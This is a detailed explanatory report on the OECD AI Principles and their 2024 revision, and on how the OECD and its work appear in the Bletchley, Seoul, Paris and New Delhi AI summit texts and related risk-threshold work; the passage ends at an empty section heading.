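# The OECD and its AI Principles at the AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

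## The OECD, its AI Principles and the AI summits

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris. It collects economic and social data, compares national policies and writes policy standards for its 38 member countries, most of them rich. In May 2019 it adopted the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence, a set of ten principles called the OECD AI Principles. Since November 2023 governments have met at a separate series of AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The OECD has taken part in the summits and launched a project of its own at the Paris one, but it did not found them and does not run them. How far its work shaped what governments did there is disputable, and depends partly on how the OECD and the summits differ in structure.

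Twenty countries signed the OECD's founding convention on 14 December 1960, and 18 more have joined since. The OECD's members include the United States, Japan, Korea and most of Europe, but not China, India or Brazil. A permanent staff, the Secretariat, serves committees of national officials, including the Digital Policy Committee, which handles AI. In 2022 that committee set up a Working Party on AI Governance, which does most of the detailed work on AI.

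### What a Recommendation commits a country to

The AI Principles are an OECD Recommendation, which is not legally binding. An OECD Decision, by contrast, legally binds every member that does not abstain when the Council, the organisation's governing body, adopts it. According to the notes published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation is a "political commitment", with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to implement it. Adherents are the countries, OECD members or not, that have formally accepted it.

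The Recommendation contains no penalties, no inspections and no deadline for national laws. It requires the OECD's own committee, rather than the adherents, to review and report on how countries are applying the Principles, within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that.

The OECD (2025) holds that its non-binding standards have a high level of implementation, and credits this to evidence, consensus and periodic review. This is the OECD's assessment of its own work. For its first five-year review of the AI Principles, the OECD (2024) drew mainly on a survey that national officials fill in twice a year. It found that 41 of the 46 countries then adhering to the Principles had a national AI strategy, and it counted 850 policy initiatives across the adherents and the European Union. Governments had many other reasons to write AI strategies in those years, so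 these figures are weak evidence that the Principles had any effect. The review has better evidence in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which both adopted the OECD's definition of an "AI system", because copied wording is much easier to trace to its source than shared values are.

The number of countries adhering to the AI Principles has grown slowly. In May 2019, 42 countries signed up: the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as listed in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica later became OECD members. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had also adhered by December 2023, bringing the total to 46. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025 and was then one of ten non-member adherents, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with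 global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). The most recent figure is 50, which OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann gave to a panel in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). An OECD overview page still gives 47, which looks like an older count.

### The ten principles of 2019

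Five of the ten are values for everyone involved with AI, and above all for "AI actors", the OECD's term for the organisations and people who play an active part in an AI system's life, from design to operation. In the OECD's original wording they come to this:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet, such as lower inequality.
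- Human-centred values and fairness: respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards that leave room for human decisions.
- Transparency and explainability: tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and let those it harms challenge the outcome.
- Robustness, security and safety: build systems that work properly, even under foreseeable misuse, and pose no unreasonable safety risk.
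- Accountability: answer for the proper working of the system, according to one's role.

The other five are recommendations to governments:

- Research and development: invest public money for the long term, and encourage private investment.
- A digital ecosystem: foster the data, infrastructure and means of sharing knowledge that trustworthy AI needs.
- A policy environment: help systems move from research to use, including through controlled trials, and review existing rules.
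- Human capacity and the labour market: train people, and support workers whom AI displaces.
- International co-operation: develop technical standards and comparable statistics with other countries.

The Principles don't rank their values against each other or set a limit on acceptable risk. Most governments could accept them without changing policy, which probably helps to explain why 42 signed at once.

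### The revision of 3 May 2024

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The new definition allows the objectives to be explicit or implicit and adds "content" to the outputs, so that it covers chatbots and image generators. On 3 May 2024 ministers meeting at the OECD adopted a wider revision of the principles.

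The largest change for safety is a new clause calling for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. The 2019 text had no equivalent; the closest wording was a mention of "capacity for human determination" among the safeguards for human rights. But the new clause does not specify who should build these mechanisms, and it leaves "undue harm" undefined, so a company and a regulator could both accept the clause and disagree about when it applies.

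The 2019 principles did not mention misinformation, but the revised version addresses it twice. Respect for human rights and democratic values now includes dealing with misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, subject to freedom of expression. Under the safety principle, mechanisms should also protect the integrity of information "where technically feasible". The revision also widened the idea of misuse, so AI actors should now guard against uses outside a system's intended purpose, whether deliberate or accidental.

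The OECD also made several smaller edits. It moved the passages on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, and extended them to co-operation with suppliers and users. It added labour and intellectual property rights to the list of risks. AI actors should now disclose a system's capabilities and limitations, but the duty to explain an individual output applies only "where feasible and useful", a qualification that the 2019 text did not have. Governments should make their rules interoperable with those of other jurisdictions, so that a company can satisfy several sets of rules without starting afresh for each.

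Both revisions fell close to a summit. The Council adopted the new definition six days after Bletchley ended, and ministers adopted the wider revision 18 days before Seoul began. The OECD's own schedule explains these dates well enough. The Digital Policy Committee had approved the definition on 16 October 2023, before Bletchley opened, and the Council had ordered a five-year review in 2019. The content of the revisions also suggests that they were not a response to Bletchley. The OECD gave the rise of generative AI as a main reason for the changes, and the revised principles do not single out the most advanced models, which were the main subject at Bletchley.

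### The Hiroshima AI Process and GPAI

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, led work on the most advanced models, with support from the OECD. It began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders published guiding principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Code is a voluntary list of 11 actions, which include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what models can and cannot do, protecting them against theft, and helping users recognise AI-made content. It is addressed to companies, whereas the OECD Recommendation commits governments. At first nobody had a way to check who was following it. After G7 ministers met in Trento in March 2024, the G7 called on the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the Code. The OECD launched the resulting reporting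 framework at the Paris summit.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brought the OECD closer to countries outside its membership. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI in 2020 as a forum where governments and experts could work on AI together. GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI in July 2024, at a GPAI meeting in New Delhi that was separate from the later AI summit there. The merged body kept the GPAI name and began with 44 countries, by the OECD's count: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46.

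The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes how GPAI works. All member countries take part on an equal footing, so India and Brazil have a standing there that they lack in the OECD itself. The OECD Secretariat supports the work, and a plenary of members meets twice a year to approve the programme. A new country needs the consent of all existing members and must pay €20,000 a year and adhere to the OECD Recommendation. This last condition gives governments a concrete reason to adhere that the Recommendation alone does not. GPAI's membership still differs from the list of adherents. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had adhered by 2023 but are not in GPAI. India, Senegal and Serbia were in the merged GPAI from the start but were not among the adherents in December 2023.

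### The summits

The British government called the first summit to discuss "frontier AI", its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Later hosts continued the series and broadened its subject.

| Dates | Place and host | Name | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and start joint work on them |
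| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, Korea, with the UK as co-host | AI Seoul Summit | Continue the work on safety, and add innovation and inclusivity |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Act on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
| February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit | Use AI in the service of humanity, for inclusive growth and innovation centred on people |

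The purpose given for New Delhi comes from GPAI (2026), whose ministerial council met alongside that summit. Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027. The first summit had safety in its title, but by the third, safety was one theme among several. The Paris and New Delhi agendas are closer to the OECD's ordinary work than Bletchley's was, because the OECD's Principles were always about growth, skills and trust as much as about danger.

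The OECD is a standing organisation whose membership is fixed until the members agree to admit a new one. Its staff and committees work on a subject from year to year, so they can write a review that the Council orders for five years later. At the summits, the host draws up the guest list, sets the agenda and leads the drafting of whatever the governments agree. The series has no secretariat, so a promise from one summit lasts only if the next host or an outside body takes it up. This gives the OECD an obvious opportunity, and in its submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, the OECD (2026) presents itself in much that role, as a supplier of definitions, data and existing frameworks that others can use without duplicating the work.

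The summits include China, which joined the Bletchley declaration but is not a member of the OECD or of GPAI. To agree to any summit text that relies on the OECD, China therefore has to accept the work of an organisation it does not belong to. However, in June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's. China has thus already accepted much of the substance in a forum where it has a seat, and a summit host who wants its agreement might find it easier to cite the G20 version.

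Three kinds of evidence bear on the OECD's influence. The texts agreed at the summits show whether governments jointly chose to name the OECD, and for what task, but not who asked for the mention or whether anyone acted on it. Records of participation show what the OECD did at the summits and between them. The OECD wrote much of this record itself, and a speech or a side event does not prove that a government changed its mind. The reports that companies have filed under the Hiroshima framework come closest to showing what happens in practice. They show which developers used a tool that the OECD built and what they were willing to disclose through it, but not whether any of them made its models safer as a result.

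## What the summit declarations say about the OECD

Governments agreed six main texts at the four summits. The OECD appears in two of them, one from Seoul and one from Paris. Its AI Principles appear only in the Seoul text, which ten countries and the European Union agreed. The British hosts of the Bletchley summit said more about the OECD, but in a summary they wrote alone.

### Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the text of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. These governments promised four times to work with or through "existing international fora", but listed none. The text does not mention the OECD. The only organisation named is the United Nations, as part of a reference to the Sustainable Development Goals.

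The governments came closest to mentioning the OECD's work in a sentence on the relevance of cooperation, "where appropriate", on "common principles and codes of conduct". That description fits both the OECD's Principles and the G7's Code of Conduct. The governments also listed "transparency and explainability" and "accountability" among the issues to address, and both are headings in the OECD's Principles. But the G20 AI Principles have the same headings, and both terms were common in AI ethics by 2023, so the overlap is weak evidence that the terms came from the OECD.

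The other records of the summit contain little more about the OECD. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which covers the eight roundtables of the first day, refers only to "multilateral fora". The UK government's notes on the second day, published under the same title, recommend drawing on GPAI and on work within "multilateral organisations". That day, ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies also backed government-led testing of new models. Their plans, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), include taking account of "any established international standards" but again do not mention the OECD.

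The exception is the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), where the OECD appears in four passages:

- Digital ministers had agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They noted that it could complement work at the OECD, GPAI and a UN advisory body.
- Participants welcomed two OECD projects as contributions to a "robust evidence base": the AI Futures expert group, which the OECD set up in April 2023 to study generative AI, and the AI Policy Observatory, its website on national AI policies.
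- "The UK and other parties" affirmed the "vital role" of organisations such as the OECD and GPAI in supplying evidence and guidance, so that different countries' approaches could work together.
- "Several countries" welcomed the "forthcoming review" of the 2019 Recommendation.

The British drafters chose a different subject for each of these sentences. If everyone present had welcomed the OECD's review, the UK would have had good reason to say so, so "several countries" probably means that many delegations did not comment. The UK also took care to add that the Recommendation had informed the G20's principles, which China accepts. In the next sentence it credited UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics with "the broadest current international applicability". Participants expected the G7's Hiroshima principles and Code, rather than the OECD's Principles, to set a baseline for the leading developers.

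### Seoul

In paragraph 8 of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders "welcome the recently updated OECD AI principles". They also aim to strengthen cooperation by engaging with the OECD, the UN, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and GPAI. In the same sentence, they welcome a UN General Assembly resolution on AI because it "solidified the global understanding" that AI systems need safeguards. They give no reason for welcoming the OECD's Principles and do not promise to apply them.

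Nine of the ten countries are OECD members, and the tenth, Singapore, had adhered to the Recommendation, so these governments were largely welcoming their own decision.

Paragraph 3 probably mattered more for what the OECD did next, although it doesn't mention the OECD. In it, the leaders wrote that they "continue to focus on supporting the operationalisation" of the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. This is a vague promise to act, whereas in diplomatic drafting "noting" something only acknowledges it and "welcoming" it expresses approval.

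The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the other Seoul texts, none of which mentions the OECD. The same leaders annexed a Statement of Intent on safety science to their Declaration, and its possible joint steps include "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" and "taking advantage of existing initiatives". The leaders could easily have cited the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which already tracked incidents reported in the international press. The OECD also had an expert group working on common definitions.

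A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a Ministerial Statement, in which they planned to identify risk thresholds for frontier models. They cited the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, a Security Council resolution and the interim version of Bengio's report. These outside documents all directly concern severe risks, which the OECD's Principles cover in less detail.

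Sixteen companies also made promises at Seoul. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. The companies undertook to align their risk thresholds with "relevant international agreements" that bind their home governments, and to take account of "international standards". A generous reading of one of those phrases could include the OECD Recommendation, but the companies did not name it.

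### Paris

The declaration from the Paris summit mentions the OECD but not its AI Principles. Paragraph 3 of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) starts by "acknowledging existing multilateral initiatives on AI". It then lists documents from the UN, UNESCO and the African Union by title, but for the OECD it refers only to "the works of" the organisation. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), opens the paragraph with "Prenant acte" ("taking note"), which is even more reserved than "acknowledging".

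The drafters also used "the works of" for the Council of Europe and the European Union, so the phrase was not a slight aimed at the OECD. They did so even though the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU's AI Act carry more legal force than UNESCO's Recommendation. Membership better explains the choice. UNESCO's is close to universal, so China, India and the African signatories could all accept its document as partly theirs. But the drafters also named the Hiroshima AI Process, which belongs to the G7, so membership does not explain the whole list.

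Governments had settled the wording about the OECD before the summit opened on 10 February. A copy of the statement that the Council of the EU (2025) circulated on 7 February already has paragraph 3 in its final form, and the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member governments had voted for the statement by the evening of 6 February. The statement therefore cannot have mentioned the OECD because of anything it did at the summit. The early deadline may help to explain why governments did not mention the reporting framework that the OECD launched there, though they promised to "continue the work on AI transparency".

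Some copies of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement list the OECD as a signatory, but the final official list does not. One version has 73 entries, with the OECD at number 63 and GPAI at 65 under its French initials, PMIA. This list also appears in an English press release from the Élysée, the French president's office. It includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and mixes governments with organisations such as Hugging Face and Sciences Po. The version on the Canadian prime minister's website and the Élysée's French text both have 60 entries, all of them countries except for the EU and the African Union Commission. The shorter list corrects the errors over Estonia and Cambodia, so it is almost certainly the later one. It also drops the UN, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, so the OECD's removal does not suggest that it withdrew its support.

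Thirty-one of the OECD's 38 members are on the final list. Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Israel, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States are missing.

According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the text but refused to sign because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions around national security". In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, a Downing Street spokesman denied suspicions that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US." Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that the UK had signed other agreements in Paris on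 sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

The United States "declined to set out its reasons", according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors. The best clue is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported, against "excessive regulation".

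Neither government is on record as objecting to the mention of the OECD. Britain's complaint about global governance is somewhat relevant, since a list of a dozen bodies and documents does not specify which of them should do what. But both countries stayed in the OECD, and both had welcomed the revised Principles at Seoul nine months earlier, though that was before the UK changed government in July 2024 and the US in January 2025.

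### New Delhi

A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom were again among the endorsers of a summit declaration, but the text does not mention the OECD. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration has the support of 87 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as the EU and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development. The endorsers promised to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", but named only initiatives produced by the summit itself, such as a Trusted AI Commons for sharing tools and benchmarks. They only took note of most of these initiatives.

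The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated nine days before the summit's final text, does not mention any outside organisation either. So negotiators did not remove a mention of the OECD in those nine days, though an earlier draft could have included one. Thirty-five OECD members endorsed the declaration, four more than in Paris, so its members' participation evidently does not ensure that a declaration mentions the OECD.

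### Do governments name the Principles only among the like-minded?

| Document | Who agreed it | OECD named? | AI Principles named? | Verb used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | No | No | None |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement, 2023 | UK as chair, for ten countries, the EU and AI companies | No | No | None |
| Bletchley roundtable summaries, 2023 | UK as chair | No | No | None |
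| Bletchley Chair's Summary, 2023 | UK alone | Yes | Yes, as the 2019 Recommendation | "noted", "welcomed", "affirmed" |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "welcome" |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | No | No | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries, without China, and the EU | No | No | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | No | No | None |
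| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No | "acknowledging" |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, including China, the US and the UK, the EU and IFAD | No | No | None |

This table could be read as showing that governments name the Principles only when everyone present already accepts them. All ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration had adhered to the Recommendation. France's wording also varied with the other signatories. The bilateral *Canada – France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), cites the OECD Recommendation by name. As host in Paris, France accepted only a reference to "the works of" the OECD.

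The Ministerial Statement left out the Principles even though China did not sign it, so China's absence cannot explain why they were welcomed elsewhere at the Seoul summit. Adherence is a better explanation. Eight of the 27 countries behind the Ministerial Statement had not adhered to the Principles by December 2023, the latest count before the summit: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Any of them might have objected to praise for a standard it had not accepted.

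But agreement among the signatories is not enough to get the OECD mentioned. The ten countries and the EU that welcomed the Principles in the Seoul Declaration also took part in the safety-testing statement and signed the Statement of Intent, and neither text mentions the OECD. Those two texts deal with testing and research, while the Seoul Declaration has a paragraph on other international initiatives, where the OECD fits naturally. The Ministerial Statement has no such paragraph, and it omits the G7, the G20 and the Hiroshima Process as well as the OECD. Timing probably helped too, since the Principles had been revised only 18 days before the Seoul Declaration.

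The Paris Statement is the fairest test because it lists initiatives and has a mixed group of signatories, and it omits the Principles. With only one case on each side, the evidence is thin. The Principles are probably easier to name when the audience adheres to them, but the kind of text seems to matter at least as much.

### Did Bletchley shape the 2024 revision?

The summits could also have influenced the OECD, which revised its Principles six months after Bletchley. The timing is not evidence of this, because the five-year review was due by May 2024 regardless. However, the Council had asked for a report, not new wording, and the OECD review found the existing text "fit for purpose overall". The review schedule therefore doesn't show where each amendment came from.

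The OECD itself linked one amendment to Bletchley. The review proposed the clause on overriding, repairing or decommissioning AI systems "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control", which it described as a key topic at Bletchley and at the coming summits in Korea and France. One Bletchley roundtable dealt entirely with loss of control, and the notes on another, about the role of scientists, include a call for "non-removable off switches". The Chair's Summary also reports a suggestion that AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch". The clause that OECD ministers adopted is far milder, but it addresses the same concern.

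The OECD attributed other amendments, such as those on misinformation and intellectual property, to generative AI. In December 2023, a month after Bletchley, it sent national delegates a questionnaire, which reused questions about advanced AI that it had prepared for the G7's Hiroshima Process. Only seven respondents answered the question about the main risks, and most of them chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Those answers are unlikely to have led to an override clause, although adherents also ranked the alignment of AI systems with human values among their priorities.

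The OECD gave the summit discussions as its reason for a specific clause, so Bletchley probably put that clause on the OECD's agenda, or at least made it easier to adopt. It does not seem to have changed much else in the revision. The stated reason is not conclusive, because officials sometimes cite a prominent event to help a proposal along, and researchers were debating loss of control long before Bletchley. Still, no summit text contains equally good evidence that the OECD influenced the summits.

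### What a mention is worth

The OECD's inclusion in a diplomatic list shows that no signatory objected strongly enough to have it removed. This had some significance in Paris, because China was one of the signatories. But a host can easily add another name to a list, and leaving one out may annoy the governments that value it. Deleting the OECD from the Paris Statement would not have required any country to do anything differently.

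None of these texts gives the OECD a task, which would be better evidence that governments wanted to rely on it. They do give tasks to others. At Bletchley, governments backed a scientific report, and the UK chose Bengio to lead it. In Paris, they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, an autonomous body within the OECD's framework. They also called for a network of observatories on AI and jobs but did not say who should run it, though the OECD already had a research programme on the subject. The Seoul leaders' support for putting the Hiroshima Code into operation comes closest to describing work that the OECD later did, but the G7 assigned it that work.

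## What the OECD did at the summits and between them

The OECD attended every summit, but the early records show little of what it did there. The attendance list for Bletchley in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes seven multilateral organisations: the OECD, the UN, UNESCO, GPAI, the Council of Europe, the European Commission and the International Telecommunication Union. The UK published the names of organisations but not of people, so it is unclear who represented the OECD. The UK government did not name the OECD among the participants in the leaders' session on safety testing.

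The list of multilateral organisations was shorter for Seoul. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the European Commission, the UN and the OECD. The OECD joined the leaders' session on 21 May, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a research organisation, reported that the heads of the UN and the OECD attended this virtual meeting; the OECD's head would have been Mathias Cormann. The UK government's published programme for the ministers' session the next day mentions 30 countries, the EU and the UN, but not the OECD, which may have attended anyway. If it did not, it missed the session at which ministers made the promise about risk thresholds that the OECD later worked on.

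### Side events in Paris and New Delhi

The third summit took place in the OECD's home city, and the OECD did far more there. It announced beforehand that Cormann would attend a high-level roundtable on trust on 10 February 2025 and the plenary with heads of state on 11 February. The OECD also listed 13 other events between 6 and 12 February that it was hosting, co-organising or joining. The main ones were:

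| Theme | Event | Partners or hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | First conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, 6–7 February | The association, at OECD headquarters |
| Safety | Panel on risk thresholds, 7 February | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Safety | Launch of a project to map AI safety tools, 9 February | Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, through GPAI |
| Standards | Panels on standards, risk management and human rights, 11 February | UN Human Rights, AI Standards Hub, SaferAI |
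| Data protection | Two roundtables on data governance and privacy, 11 February | The Korean and French data protection authorities |
| Information integrity | Event on information manipulation, 11 February | VIGINUM, a French government agency |
| Energy | Event on AI's use of energy and water, 12 February | IEEE, an engineers' association |

The OECD also launched the Hiroshima reporting framework on 7 February, along with a survey on software that manages workers. The survey covered more than 6,000 firms in six countries, so the OECD must have started it long before the summit. It probably started much of the week's other material well in advance too, and the summit affected the timing of the material's release more than its content.

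These events could hardly have changed the Paris Statement, because only two of the 13 had begun when EU governments approved it. But they brought OECD staff together with people who write rules. One panel on 11 February looked for good practices in the safety frameworks of advanced AI developers, and for ways to audit them. *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* (OECD, 2025) lists the speakers, who include Kilian Gross of the European Commission, a representative of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and two OECD officials.

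In New Delhi a year later the OECD had a smaller programme, more closely tied to the summit's own work. The OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action* (2026) describes three public sessions:

- On 17 February, the OECD, Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft discussed transparency, using the Hiroshima reporting framework as their main example.
- On the same day, a panel on open-source safety tools launched a call for developers to submit tools to an OECD catalogue. The co-hosts included the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute under a new name), Mozilla and Mistral AI.
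- On 20 February, the OECD and the Dutch government held a session on AI in food systems, which drew on a summit working group that the Netherlands and Indonesia chaired.

Cormann gave a keynote on 20 February and spoke on a panel about coordinating AI safety. Ministers from GPAI's member countries held a closed meeting the same day, co-chaired by Singapore and Korea. According to the co-chairs' statement, GPAI's projects include live data on computing capacity, a contribution to the summit's Trusted AI Commons, and a policy toolkit for economies worldwide that countries and organisations outside GPAI are helping to create.

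### Incident reporting and the UN

Between summits, the OECD worked with many of the same governments elsewhere. In March 2024 it commented on the interim report of a UN advisory body on AI. In September 2024 it announced closer cooperation with the UN on AI governance (OECD, 2024).

The OECD also repeatedly raised incident reporting. In a speech at a GPAI summit in December 2024, it proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents and hazards (OECD, 2024). It cited a 53-fold rise since late 2022 in generative AI incidents and hazards reported by reputable news outlets. Some of that rise must reflect growing press interest, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the count started from almost nothing. According to Digital Watch, Cormann still described the framework in New Delhi 14 months later as work in progress that might one day develop into an international response centre.

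### The International AI Safety Report

At first, the OECD had no formal role in the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio's team writes the report with advice from an international panel. The UK announced the panel in February 2024, in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, with members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The UK government (2024) described the same membership when the interim report came out that May.

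By January 2025 the OECD had a seat on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio (2025), in that report, lists Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, as a member. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director in the same directorate, held the seat by July 2025, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The seat brings limited influence, because the panel gives "technical feedback only" and the writers decide what goes in the report.

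The OECD's research had more effect on the report than its seat did. On 14 November 2024 Bengio presented a draft to the OECD's AI Futures expert group, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell co-chairs with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. According to the OECD's summary (2024), members then discussed their own plans for 2025. They favoured scenarios of how AI capabilities might develop, because they thought such work was the group's comparative advantage.

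Scenarios of that kind appear in the second report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Bengio's foreword credits new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the chapter on future capabilities sets out four OECD scenarios for 2030:

- Progress stalls: AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of human support.
- Progress slows: they are useful assistants that can work with a computer and correct their own errors, but learn new skills poorly.
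- Progress continues: they complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month, with only high-level direction.
- Progress accelerates: they match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own, though most still lag behind at physical tasks.

The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible. Their inclusion in the report is good evidence that the OECD's work was useful in preparing it, but not that any government has planned around them.

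### The thresholds promised in Seoul

The OECD took up a summit promise most directly in its work on risk thresholds. In the Ministerial Statement of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out plans to identify the point at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats this as a key next step for the summit series. The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, so even completing everything they planned would not have given them agreed thresholds by then.

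The OECD and its partners began this work without a request from the ministers. The partners included the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* lists Seoul first among its reasons, which also include the EU's AI Act and the companies' own policies.

The consultation ran on an OECD website from 26 July to 1 October 2024, three weeks past its original deadline. It had six open questions:

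- Which publications on thresholds are useful?
- How appropriate are thresholds based on computing power?
- What other types would be valuable?
- How can governments or companies set thresholds and measure systems against them?
- What should happen to systems that exceed one?
- What else should the OECD keep in mind?

Forty-five people replied.

The expert survey followed from mid-September to mid-October. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements under 13 questions, which covered what thresholds should be like, who should set and check them, and what should follow when a system exceeds one. The survey distinguished four types:

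- A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model.
- A capability threshold is a level of ability, paired with the safeguards it calls for.
- A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm.
- A red line is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

### What the experts agreed on

Respondents scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

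| Statement | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Companies should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Countries should harmonise thresholds internationally | 1.14 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
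| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should strictly rule out deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed much more about the form of thresholds than about how to set them. Asked what a risk threshold should rest on, they gave similarly lukewarm support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They agreed that nobody yet has reliable methods for estimating the risks (1.23) or knows which safeguards are adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). The survey had no question about where any threshold should lie, so it could help governments design a process but could not supply the proposals the ministers had wanted.

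Respondents from companies and other respondents disagreed most about training compute. Those from companies tended to reject using it to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Company respondents were also less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Because their employers would have to comply, the gap is a better guide to the politics of thresholds than the overall averages. In the consultation, 26 people wanted compute thresholds only alongside other types of threshold, and three thought they were enough on their own.

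The sample has serious limits. Most of the people invited already belonged to the OECD's network, and two-thirds of those who gave a country lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. The survey therefore reveals little about opinion in countries such as Kenya or Indonesia, whose ministers had also agreed to the Seoul text. Only 116 people finished the questionnaire, and the breakdown by sector appears to cover only them, which would make the company group about 25 people. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that the questions may have implied that they are. Some members of the AI Futures group had raised doubts about thresholds when they saw early results in November 2024. They suggested that a threshold suits cases where risk rises steeply past some value, as with speed limits, and may not suit others.

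### The panel of 7 February 2025

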